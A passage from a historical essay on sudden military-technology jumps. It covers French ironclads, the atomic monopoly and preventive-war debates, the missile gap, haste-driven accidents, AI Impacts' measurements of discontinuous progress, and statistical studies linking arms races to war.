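In November 1860 France ordered ten more seagoing ironclads, which took between about four and nearly seven years to complete. Nine of the ten had wooden hulls, and historians disagree about why. Breemer doubts that France was short of iron, since it produced 872,000 tons of pig iron in 1858 and an all-iron La Gloire would have needed about 2,000. He thinks Dupuy de Lôme wanted to try different building methods. Lambert argues that France chose wood because it required no new dockyard equipment and the yards could use timber already in store. The slow construction fits Lambert's account better, because a country can have plenty of raw iron and still lack the workshops to turn it into ships and armour quickly.

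Britain produced more than four times as much pig iron as France. Its commercial shipyards already built in iron, and the navy minister Lord Clarence Paget told the cabinet that they could turn out warships "in almost any numbers". The royal dockyards could not yet build in iron, but they had nine half-built wooden battleships, with seasoned timber and in most cases engines. The Admiralty converted seven of them into ironclads. The first, Royal Oak, was ready in May 1863, nearly two years before any of the ten French ships it was meant to match. Some of Britain's old stock therefore kept its value after the jump, because unfinished wooden battleships could be converted quickly into armoured ones.

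Britain also had more money. Its naval budget reached £13.3 million in 1861. Lindsay, who thought Britain was overspending, put France's at just under £5 million, though French ministers were giving British visitors misleading figures. Ironclads were a small part of the British total. The navy ordered about four a year for £1 million, and the wooden ships they replaced would have cost at least £600,000. In December 1861 Napoleon gave up raising extra funds without consulting his parliament, and Lambert treats this as the effective end of the race.

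Then the guns improved. Late in 1862 the engineer Joseph Whitworth fired a shot through a copy of Warrior's armour, and a new British six-ton gun could soon pierce any French ship. The French navy's guns, mostly old ones with rifling added, could not pierce British armour, and replacing them would have been slow and expensive. France had made Britain's wooden fleet obsolete, but within about two years of La Gloire's entry into service, better guns had begun to make the French ironclads obsolete too. A weaker competitor can choose when to trigger one reset, but if there are more, the advantage is likely to go to whoever can afford replacements each time. In this case that was Britain, the old leader.

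It is less clear that La Gloire made the two countries race harder. They had been competing in wooden steam battleships since the early 1850s. An April 1859 count in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, an archive of Victorian periodicals, gives France 40 and Britain 50, including those under construction, up from 2 and 17 in 1852. British naval spending rose steeply after 1859, but Lambert attributes the high cost mainly to crews serving in China, North America and elsewhere. Armoured ships seem to have changed what the two navies built more than how much effort they put into building.

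### The invasion scare and the forts

Many people in Britain feared a French invasion in 1859 and 1860, but such fears predated the ironclad. Sir John Burgoyne, the army's head of fortifications, had helped start a similar scare in 1847. On 23 July 1860 Palmerston asked Parliament for money to fortify the dockyards. In the Hansard record, he spoke less about armour than about France's 600,000 soldiers and steam, which let an army cross the Channel whatever the wind. He dismissed the idea that anyone hoped to conquer Britain, and said the likelier danger was a sudden landing to burn the dockyards, leaving the navy unable to repair its ships.

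A royal commission had recommended spending £11 million. Palmerston proposed borrowing £9 million and spending it over three or four years, beginning with £2 million. The radical MP John Bright predicted that the forts would cost twice the official estimate. William Gladstone, the finance minister, nearly resigned over the loan. He argued that if France had wanted to attack, it would have done so in 1857, when much of the British army was fighting a rebellion in India.

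Lambert believes that Palmerston deliberately encouraged the alarm, and only sometimes half-believed it, because he needed public support for higher spending. Forts suited his purpose because they protected the targets that the French ironclads threatened. But little of the work was finished when he died in October 1865, and France had already given up by then. If the forts deterred anyone, they did so by showing that Britain was willing to pay.

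Both governments considered attacking the other's naval bases. In 1860 the French ambassador warned that Britain would lose its dockyards if it did not support French policy in what is now Romania. The British navy planned to destroy Cherbourg, the French base across the Channel, and kept about 200 gunboats largely for such attacks. The Duke of Somerset, the minister in charge of the navy, told Palmerston that in a war Britain would have "no safety or repose" until it had destroyed the French fleet. But he was discussing what Britain would have to do once a war had begun, and Lambert describes no plan on either side to start one.

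Neither country had much to gain from a war. France had to expect that Prussia and Austria would take advantage of it, and Britain wanted nothing in Europe except peace. The timing of the jump also made a French strike unattractive. At first France had the only ironclad, but one ship was too few to risk against the whole British navy. Its lead was widest in late August 1862, at six ironclads to two, but Britain completed two more within six weeks. A British strike to stop the French programme also made little sense, because ministers expected to outbuild France.

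France also made no attempt to hide its ships, since a secret fleet could not frighten Britain, and British officials obtained detailed drawings of them. Even so, people on both sides of the British debate misjudged French strength. In February 1861 Somerset feared that France would soon have sixteen ironclads to Britain's seven, but France did not have sixteen until 1867. In April 1861 Lindsay told Parliament that he doubted France had ordered the ten extra ships, though it had done so in November 1860.

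### HMS Captain and the question of haste

On the night of 6–7 September 1870, the turret ship HMS Captain capsized in a gale off Cape Finisterre, killing nearly 500 men, including its designer, Captain Cowper Coles. Coles had patented a revolving gun turret in 1859. A turret allows a few heavy guns to fire in almost any direction, but it weighs so much that designers kept the decks of turret ships close to the water. Coles wanted such a ship to carry a full set of masts and sails so that it could cross oceans. Wind in the sails makes a ship lean, and a low deck goes under water sooner, after which the ship quickly loses its ability to right itself.

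The navy's designers distrusted the plan, but Coles campaigned in the press and in Parliament until the Admiralty let him build the ship with a private firm, Laird Brothers. The ship was about 800 tons heavier than designed, so its deck sat even closer to the water.

The court martial on the loss of Captain found that the ship floated about two feet too deep and had dangerously little stability for the sail it carried. It concluded that the navy had built the ship in deference to public opinion, against the views of its own design department. It also regretted that the navy had either let the ship join the fleet before establishing its stability by calculation and experiment, or failed to tell its commander the results.

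The corner-cutting described in that last finding came from a quarrel within Britain over who should design warships. Competition with France does not explain it well. The Admiralty ordered Captain in November 1866, two months after Britain had regained its lead in ironclads, and France was losing a war against Prussia when the ship sank. Foreign rivalry contributed at most indirectly, through the American Civil War, which had made turret ships famous.

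Unfamiliar technology also contributed. Breemer explains that shipbuilders used to wood could not easily judge the weight of iron parts, so a stiffening piece might be 25% too heavy without anyone noticing. Several early ironclads floated two feet or more too deep. Most had decks high enough that this was only a nuisance, but Captain lacked that margin. A jump in technology can cause accidents by making experience less useful, even when nobody is in a hurry.

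When France really was ahead, the Admiralty was fairly cautious. In February 1861 the navy's senior officers asked for ten new iron ships and the conversion of ten old sailing battleships. Somerset was reluctant to order more iron ships before Warrior had been to sea, and he rejected converting the old sailing ships because they would not last. By early June he had ordered one iron ship and the conversion of five half-built hulls. He could risk waiting because British yards could make up the lost time.

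## The atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile

In August 1945 the United States devastated Hiroshima and Nagasaki with a single bomb each. It was the only country with such a weapon for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. AI Impacts ranks the atomic bomb among the largest breaks from trend in its collection. In August 1957 the Soviet Union became the first country to test an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. Many Americans concluded that their large lead in bombers would soon be worthless.

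### What the bomb made obsolete

The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of the wartime air campaigns, estimated that it would have taken 220 B-29 bombers with ordinary bombs to do the damage that one did with an atomic bomb at Hiroshima. Large fleets of conventional bombers and air defences therefore both lost much of their value. On one day in August 1944, British defenders stopped 97 of the 101 flying bombs that Germany sent towards London. The strategist Bernard Brodie pointed out that this would have been no comfort if the other four had been atomic.

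Armies and navies lost far less. The first atomic bombs weighed about 10,000 pounds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, and only large bombers could carry them. Most of those bombers needed bases fairly close to the Soviet Union, and somebody had to hold and supply the bases. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes Pincher, the first American plan for a war with the Soviet Union. The air force would attack from Britain, Egypt and India while the navy guarded the sea routes to those countries. The army would prepare an invasion in case the bombing failed.

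Bombs were also scarce. The historian David Rosenberg found that the United States had nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. In May 1949 the Harmon report, written by a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed services), predicted that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight. The Soviet army, meanwhile, could overrun much of Western Europe, so the American monopoly on the bomb did not cancel the Soviet lead on land.

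This helps explain why the United States gained so little from its monopoly. After Japan surrendered, the United States never used the bomb again and seldom threatened to. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Harry Truman sent B-29s to Britain, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and he relied on an airlift to feed the city.

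Four years as the only nuclear power left the United States well short of a decisive strategic advantage. In early 1950 a team under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, wrote *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy. *NSC 68* stated that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on Moscow. It also warned that, with weak conventional forces, the United States would have to choose between total war and doing almost nothing whenever the Soviet Union made a limited gain.

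### Both countries speed up

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. A small Soviet project already existed, and spies had supplied details of the American design, which the Soviets copied for their first bomb. They tested it in August 1949. A month earlier, the CIA had still thought mid-1950 the earliest date for a Soviet test and mid-1953 the most likely.

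The Soviet programme also neglected safety. From 1949 its plutonium plant in the Urals dumped radioactive waste into the Techa river, and villagers downstream drank the water. The hurry to match the United States is a plausible cause, since the plant started work without enough storage for its waste. But Stalin's government also mistreated workers and polluted rivers in other industries, so the rivalry may explain only part of the neglect.

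Losing its monopoly made the United States hurry. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Nitze's team judged that the United States still had a marked atomic superiority, but that a disastrous situation might arise in 1954 under existing plans. According to the National Security Council paper, annual military spending was about $15 billion in the United States and about $9 billion in the Soviet Union, though the team believed a dollar bought more fighting power in the Soviet Union. The team recommended a rapid build-up.

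*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, reports that he thought the chance of war was "considerably greater" in early 1950 than in the previous autumn, when the Soviet Union tested its bomb and Communists won the civil war in China. Even so, the government had neither approved nor begun the planned military build-up when the Korean War began in June 1950, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. The defence budget then roughly tripled. The Soviet bomb was a main reason for the plan, but it took the Korean War to get it funded.

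Some Americans thought building more atomic bombers was the wrong response to the Soviet bomb. In March 1950, a writer in the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute (1950) argued that the supposed advantages of atomic air power might disappear now that the American monopoly was over. The navy was competing with the air force for money, so its supporters had an interest in making this argument.

### The argument for preventive war

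If the American advantage was going to disappear, it might make sense to use it before it did. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, reports that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both expressed versions of this argument. Several American officers shared it. They reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so the only safe course was to destroy the enemy's bombers and bomb factories before the enemy could use them.

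General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College from 1947, had helped write a report that redefined aggression to fit this view. Under the new definition, an enemy committed an act of war by building a force meant to destroy the United States, so destroying that force would be "defensive action and not aggression". In December 1947 a board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini, in the Pacific, recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could significantly damage it. The Joint Chiefs passed the board's report to the White House and marked the relevant paragraphs for Truman's attention. They called the choice a political one for the president but, as Gentile notes, did not try to discredit the idea.

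The government did, however, object when officials advocated such a war in public. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. Soon afterwards, Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the air force removed him from his post.

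Nitze's team had already considered the idea and rejected it. An atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and Soviet troops could still occupy most of Europe and Asia. Many Americans, and even more people in allied countries, would find a surprise attack repugnant, which would make it hard to build a stable peace afterwards. The team ruled out preventive attack but allowed a preemptive one if a Soviet attack was already under way or imminent.

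Truman agreed, writing in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against reading too much into this, because Truman wrote it after deterrence had become the official doctrine. In the late 1940s, American planners were mainly preparing to win a war, and a surprise attack fitted their plans well.

The question of preventive war returned under Dwight Eisenhower, especially after the Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen device in August 1953. The next month Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of staying ready for instant retaliation year after year. If that cost threatened to drive the country to war or dictatorship, he wrote, Americans might have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility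 of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had a large thermonuclear force.

Eisenhower turned this down. In October 1954, *Summary Statement of Existing Basic National Security Policy* (Lay 1954), circulated by the National Security Council's secretary, James Lay, called for the United States to use the time before "mutual atomic plenty" to strengthen its alliances and negotiate. It also called for protecting American bombers against surprise attack. A policy draft from later that year, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, predicted that each side would soon be strongly inhibited from starting a general war. The final version rejected preventive war outright.

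Eisenhower opposed preventive war for practical as well as moral reasons. He asked senior officers what anyone would do with a victory that left a starving ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok. At a press conference in August 1954, he said he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. A leader who expects his position to improve has little reason to strike early, and Eisenhower also said that the free world now had a better chance than before to make itself proof against Communist assault, according to a report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

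### How close the United States came

Historians disagree about how seriously to take the talk of preventive war. Brodie later recalled it as a "live issue" before 1950, but only among a very small and earnest minority. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) that worry about the shifting balance went much higher in the government. A wasting asset loses value with time, as the American atomic lead was doing. Trachtenberg finds that senior officials repeatedly considered how to use this lead before it disappeared, and that their sense of the balance affected their decisions even though they never chose preventive war.

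On his account, the Soviet bomb at first made American leaders cautious. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, they feared a wider war because their build-up had barely begun. By 1953 they had many more weapons and were more willing to escalate. So a levelling jump may at first make the old leader more cautious, if that leader also thinks its other forces are weak. The temptation to strike is greatest later, when rearmament has temporarily widened the lead and everyone expects it to narrow again.

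Other scholars give more weight to morality. Scott Silverstone, in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), attributes much of the restraint to a widely shared belief that starting a preventive war would be wrong. *Historical Trends on Preemption* ranks moral aversion as probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly. It also cites the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler, which made war seem less inevitable.

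These explanations are hard to separate using the historical record. Until 1949 the United States had too few bombs to be sure of winning. By 1954 it had many more, but the Soviet Union could have devastated Western Europe and probably some American cities. No president ever had to decide whether to start a war that looked certain to succeed with few losses, so the moral objection was never tested on its own. The case does show that a large, visibly shrinking lead can prompt serious proposals for an attack at high levels of a democracy without resulting in one.

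### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the satellite Sputnik into orbit with a modified R-7, the missile it had tested in August. Americans who had doubted Soviet claims about the missile could now hear the satellite's radio signal for themselves. American intelligence had expected such a missile, though not so soon. The policy draft of late 1954 estimated that the Soviet Union would have operational ICBMs in about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest, and noted that there was no known defence against them.

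The United States had far more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union, but it kept them at a few dozen airfields. Soviet bombers would take many hours to arrive, and radar could detect them in time for American bombers to take off. Missiles might arrive with little or no warning, so with enough accurate ones, the Soviet Union could destroy most of the American bomber force on the ground.

This reset would have worked differently from the one in 1906, when a single Dreadnought was enough to make older battleships second-rate. The American bombers would have kept nearly all their value until the Soviet Union had enough missiles to threaten most of their airfields at once. American estimates of the number of Soviet missiles were badly wrong.

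In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a group of outside experts advising Eisenhower, warned that the bombers might be vulnerable by 1959 and wanted to raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Early in 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*. Some of the agencies, including air force intelligence, favoured the top of that range.

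The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* assumed for planning purposes that the first Soviet ICBMs had entered service by January 1960, even though an exhaustive review had failed to establish that the Soviet Union was producing them. An intelligence official recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that newspapers credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of launchers and the United States with none. John Kennedy made this "missile gap" a major issue in his presidential campaign that year.

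Photographs from the new Corona spy satellites helped settle the question. According to Gresham, a military writer, the June 1961 estimate was 50 to 100 Soviet ICBMs. In September the intelligence agencies cut it to 10 to 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961). Air force intelligence dissented, as the table shows, and predicted 250 by mid-1963.

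| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| Early 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 |
| September 1961, air force intelligence | About 50 in mid-1961 |
| Actual strength in 1961 | 4, plus pads at the test range |

The United States then had about 40 ICBMs, so the missile gap was roughly ten to one in its favour. The R-7 had proved powerful but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. American analysts inferred that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller missile. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had hidden this weakness by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

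France had a similar problem after La Gloire. The first country to make a new weapon work may not be ready to make many, and its first design may not be worth making in quantity. The Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe. But the United States had kept its lead in bombers, and in September 1961 most of the agencies thought the few Soviet ICBMs were only a limited threat to American nuclear forces.

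### The race that followed

The United States raced anyway. Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he approved more Atlas missiles and sped up work on the Polaris submarine. He also kept some bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Kennedy expanded the missile programme again in early 1961.

According to Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Kennedy received estimates in September 1961 that the missile gap was a myth. The American build-up continued anyway. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, asked whether the planned force was too big because it rested on exaggerated estimates, and whether it might encourage a Soviet build-up later. He had little effect. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers and ICBMs, had wanted about 10,000 of the new Minuteman missiles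 alone, but in November officials set the total number of ICBMs at 1,200. The United States eventually deployed 1,054.

The false belief in a gap only partly explains the American buildup. Eisenhower had given the Atlas missile top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes American nuclear policy throughout the Cold War as a continuous search for superiority, which suggests that the United States would have built a large force anyway. But the fear made the programme bigger and faster, and once contractors, generals and members of Congress had a stake in it, correcting the numbers was not enough to shrink it. The fear of a reset was enough to drive this expansion, whereas a small but real reset lay behind the British naval scare of 1909.

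The Soviet Union did build up its ICBM force later. An American intelligence estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1964 at 205 to 235, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than the United States. Its earlier weakness in ICBMs was probably one reason Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Historians still argue over whether he cared more about the nuclear balance or about protecting Cuba from an American invasion.

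### Why early missiles rewarded striking first

The first ICBMs were easy to destroy. They stood above ground or in lightly protected shelters, often close together, and crews needed time to fuel them before launch. A country could use all its missiles if it attacked first, but might lose most of them if it waited to be attacked.

Suppose each target holds m enemy missiles and one warhead has a probability p of destroying all of them. An attacker that fires one single-warhead missile at each target destroys, on average, m × p enemy missiles for each one it uses. If the two sides start with equal forces, the attack leaves the attacker with more missiles than its enemy when m × p is above 1, and with fewer when it is below 1.

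Imagine that each side has 100 missiles. If the defender's missiles stand in pairs and p is 0.8, the attacker can fire 50 and destroy 80, leaving it with 50 against 20. If each of the defender's missiles has its own strong shelter and p is 0.3, the same attack destroys only 15, leaving 50 against 85. (All these numbers are invented.)

A result above 1 is especially dangerous when both forces are vulnerable and about equal. *Historical Trends on Preemption* explains that even if neither side then wants a war, each would rather start one than let the other start it. This incentive for preemptive attack can exist without any jump in capability. The missile made it worse by cutting the warning time from hours to minutes.

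Submarines and silos reduced the reward for striking first. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles, and an enemy could not target it without finding it. In October 1962 the first Minuteman missiles went on alert in underground concrete silos several miles apart. They used solid fuel, so crews could launch them almost at once. Planners use the term "secure second-strike force" for weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate.

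The Soviet Union had nothing comparable until later in the 1960s. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Kaysen helped plan a small surprise attack on the few Soviet nuclear bases. Kennedy did not carry it out, and nobody could rule out a Soviet weapon getting through. The side that was well ahead was therefore the one that seriously considered striking first, once it knew how large its lead was.

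The fear of a missile gap therefore made the arms race larger but reduced the fear of attack, because the race brought Polaris and Minuteman into service sooner and made the American force much harder to destroy. Part of this improvement was lost in the 1970s, when both countries began putting several warheads on each missile, so one missile could again threaten several silos. Submarines at sea, however, remained very hard to find.

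### The R-16 disaster and the Atlas explosions

On 24 October 1960 a Soviet R-16 missile exploded on its launch pad in Kazakhstan while a crowd of engineers and soldiers was working around it. Counts of the dead range from 78 to 126. The dead included Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who was sitting close to the rocket to encourage the others. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash and hid the truth until 1989.

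The R-16 was the kind of smaller missile that the Soviet Union had been waiting for. Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket engineer, describes in his memoirs how the launch team found leaks and electrical faults after filling the tanks with a highly corrosive and poisonous fuel. It would have been safer to drain the rocket and take it away for repair, but that would have meant a long delay, and the team repaired it on the pad. About half an hour before the planned launch, someone reset a switch that controlled the order of the rocket's operations. This started the second-stage engine, whose flame burned through the full fuel tank below.

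The evidence for haste is very strong, because the managers knew the safe procedure and chose to skip it. The evidence that foreign competition caused the haste is good but less direct. The Soviet Union badly needed a usable ICBM because American missiles were entering service and Khrushchev was claiming a lead he did not have. But Nedelin also wanted a launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November, and the missile's designer was competing with another Soviet design bureau. Any one of these pressures could have made Nedelin impatient.

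The American Atlas missile is a milder example. To save time, the air force built launch sites and trained crews while engineers were still testing and changing the missile, a method it called concurrency. Builders then had to alter finished sites. Between June 1963 and May 1964, four underground Atlas sites in New Mexico and Oklahoma blew up during practice fuelling.

The US Air Force had an official policy of concurrency, which meant producing and deploying the Atlas missile while still developing it, and openly justified the hurry by the need to keep up with the Soviet Union. It is harder to blame the Atlas explosions on that hurry. The missile burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which is dangerous to handle underground even with a mature design, and the accidents happened years after the first Atlas entered service. Concurrency also began before Sputnik, so it is better evidence that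 rivalry raises risk than that a sudden jump does.

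## How often sudden jumps happen, and whether power shifts precede wars

The Dreadnought, La Gloire, the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile are famous because they had large consequences. A list of famous weapons leaves out the jumps that changed little and the power shifts that ended peacefully, so it can't be used to estimate how common either is. That requires larger samples, and researchers have built some for technology and others for disputes, wars and attacks on nuclear programmes.

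### How AI Impacts measured jumps

The researchers at AI Impacts began with inventions that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin. For each one they chose a metric, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and collected past records. They then decided whether earlier progress looked more like a straight line or like steady percentage growth. For a straight line, the size of a jump in years is

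(new record − old record) / (earlier progress per year) − (years since the old record)

For example, if a record of 100 had been rising by 2 a year, it would be expected to reach 108 after four years. A machine that reached 160 by then would represent a jump of 26 years. The researchers ignored jumps of less than ten years. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new record lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

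Grace (2020) reported results for 37 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Ten events caused robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five caused robust jumps equal to between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from the fitted trend by at least ten years, but the earlier records were too unclear for these departures to seem remarkable. The ten large jumps range from the Pyramid of Djoser, built in about 2650 BC, to a superconductor discovered in 1987. Three of them are weapons: the atomic bomb, the ICBM and the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War.

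Most progress was gradual. Of the 38 trends in the project's full data, 12 had at least one robust jump of more than a century's worth of progress. On average, these jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress, and a trend had about one per thousand years. That rate is low partly because some trends include thousands of years of poorly recorded ancient history. Neither of the AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition up to 2012, had a jump of even ten years' worth of progress.

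### Explosives and missiles

Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A nuclear chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, so engineers could not build a series of slightly better bombs leading up to it. The United States also spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices, far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before.

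The ICBM cut the shortest time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. On AI Impacts' transatlantic speed trend, this was a jump of about 500 years. Yet rockets themselves need not have improved suddenly. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts like a thrown stone, so it can go far only if it is already going fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched with just enough speed to cover a distance R moves forward at

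√(gR / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, about the shortest way across the Atlantic, that is nearly 7,000 knots. The airliner that set the transatlantic record in 1945 flew at 288 knots.

Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 had a range of about 200 miles, which by the same formula implies a speed of about 2,400 knots. It was already much faster than any aeroplane, but it didn't count towards the record because it could not cross the Atlantic. Once rockets had the range, the record jumped by their whole advantage in speed. Aeroplanes had caused a similar jump in 1919. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was about as fast as a good ocean liner, but the first plane able to cross the Atlantic nonstop was about four times as fast.

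Grace points out that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump in delivery times. A rival government that watches the right trend therefore has some warning of a jump that comes from crossing a threshold.

### How far to trust the count

The AI Impacts team looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its 12 out of 38 can't be used as the rate for technology in general. A separate survey avoided this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. It found that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 19, or 24% of the list, looked big. If a third of those 12 proved large and robust on closer study, which is only a guess, the rate would be 8%, about a quarter of the AI Impacts figure. These results are a rough starting point, because the survey relied on one person's quick reading,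 mostly of encyclopedia entries, and the people who wrote the list may have favoured dramatic inventions.

The size of a jump also depends heavily on the curve assumed for earlier progress. In round numbers, if the strength of explosives had been growing by a steady percentage, quadrupling in a thousand years, the atomic bomb came about 5,600 years early. If it had been growing along a straight line, the bomb came about three million years early. The jump is enormous on either curve, but for smaller changes the choice of curve can determine whether there was a jump at all.

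The SS Great Eastern, a British passenger ship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships instead. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if warship size is assumed to have grown by a steady percentage each year. But the warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve, and the warships made no jumps relative to it.

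The size of a jump also depends on the metric. In 1858 the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. For a short message, this was a jump equal to about 2,000 years of earlier progress, but a letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in energy per dollar, though the evidence is weak. A government deciding how many bombs it can afford may care more about energy per dollar.

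### Broken trends and worthless fleets

On many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the Great Eastern for about forty years, but it did not reset any leads. It never filled its holds, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable. La Gloire would not stand out in a record of ship sizes, but it made wooden battleships far less valuable.

The Paris Gun is a similar case. It shelled Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells rose about 25 miles, raising the altitude record by as much as 227 years of progress at the previous rate. But the shells carried little explosive, the barrel soon wore out, and the gun was accurate enough only to hit a city. Germany wanted to frighten Parisians with it. Ordinary artillery kept its value because the Paris Gun could not do the same job.

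The AI Impacts series on warship size ends in 1876, so it cannot show whether HMS Dreadnought broke a trend. Rough figures suggest that the ship was further ahead of the trend in speed than in size. HMS Warrior could make about 14 knots in 1861 and a good battleship of 1900 about 18, an improvement of about a tenth of a knot a year. At that rate, the Dreadnought's 21 knots came about 23 years early. A transatlantic liner had averaged 18.6 knots in 1884, so the speed was new only for battleships. The Dreadnought displaced about 18,000 tons, some 2,000 more than the British battleships just before it. Battleships had grown by roughly 160 tons a year since Warrior, so the jump in size equaled little more than ten years of growth.

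The number of heavy guns that could fire to one side doubled after years without change, so the earlier rate of progress was zero and the formula gives no answer. The jump would be smaller if measured by the total weight of shells, including those from medium-sized guns.

The Dreadnought was therefore at most a moderate jump by most of these measures, far smaller than the atomic bomb. It caused a reset because it did the same job as existing battleships but did it better, and because Britain and Germany could afford to build many more. The frequency of trend breaks is a poor guide to the frequency of resets, and could be too high or too low.

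A jump's effect on a lead also depends on who can copy it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that this depends on how much an innovation costs and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. If it is expensive but fits existing organisations, a rich leading country can adopt it and tends to keep its lead. If it requires deep reorganisation, an established leader may struggle more than a newcomer. By this reasoning, Britain was well placed in 1906 because the new battleships mainly required money and shipyards. The theory is hard to test because major military innovations are few and rich countries often have capable organisations too. Analysts also usually know who succeeded with an innovation before they judge how much reorganisation it required.

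### Arms races and war

Studies of war address a later step in the argument. Most test whether militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, are more likely to become wars when they follow an arms race. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that they were far more likely to. In 1983 Paul Diehl objected that he could not reproduce Wallace's measure, that it might count a build-up by only one side as an arms race, and that most of the support came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into many separate pairs of countries. Diehl's own count showed no clear difference between disputes that followed an arms race and those that did not.

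Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes and found a positive, significant relationship between arms races and escalation every time. Removing the pairs of disputing states from the world wars changed the results little. The table gives one of her counts and a provisional newer count of 2,324 confrontations between rival states.

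| Count | Became war after an arms race | Became war without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer count | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

In Sample's count, disputes that followed an arms race were roughly three times as likely to become wars as other disputes. If arms races and escalation were unrelated, a gap that large would appear by chance about three times in 10,000. About three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race still did not become wars, though Sample adds that many of the pairs of countries in those disputes were at war within five years.

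A list of disputes is biased because it omits arms races that frightened both sides so much that no dispute occurred, which are the successes of deterrence. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) addresses this by first identifying arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Arms races still made both disputes and wars more likely.

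Hostility may cause both the arms race and the war. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for this with a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate processes, and they still found a relationship between arms races and war. That makes a coincidence less likely, but it can't rule out that governments arm because they expect a war for private reasons that no dataset records.

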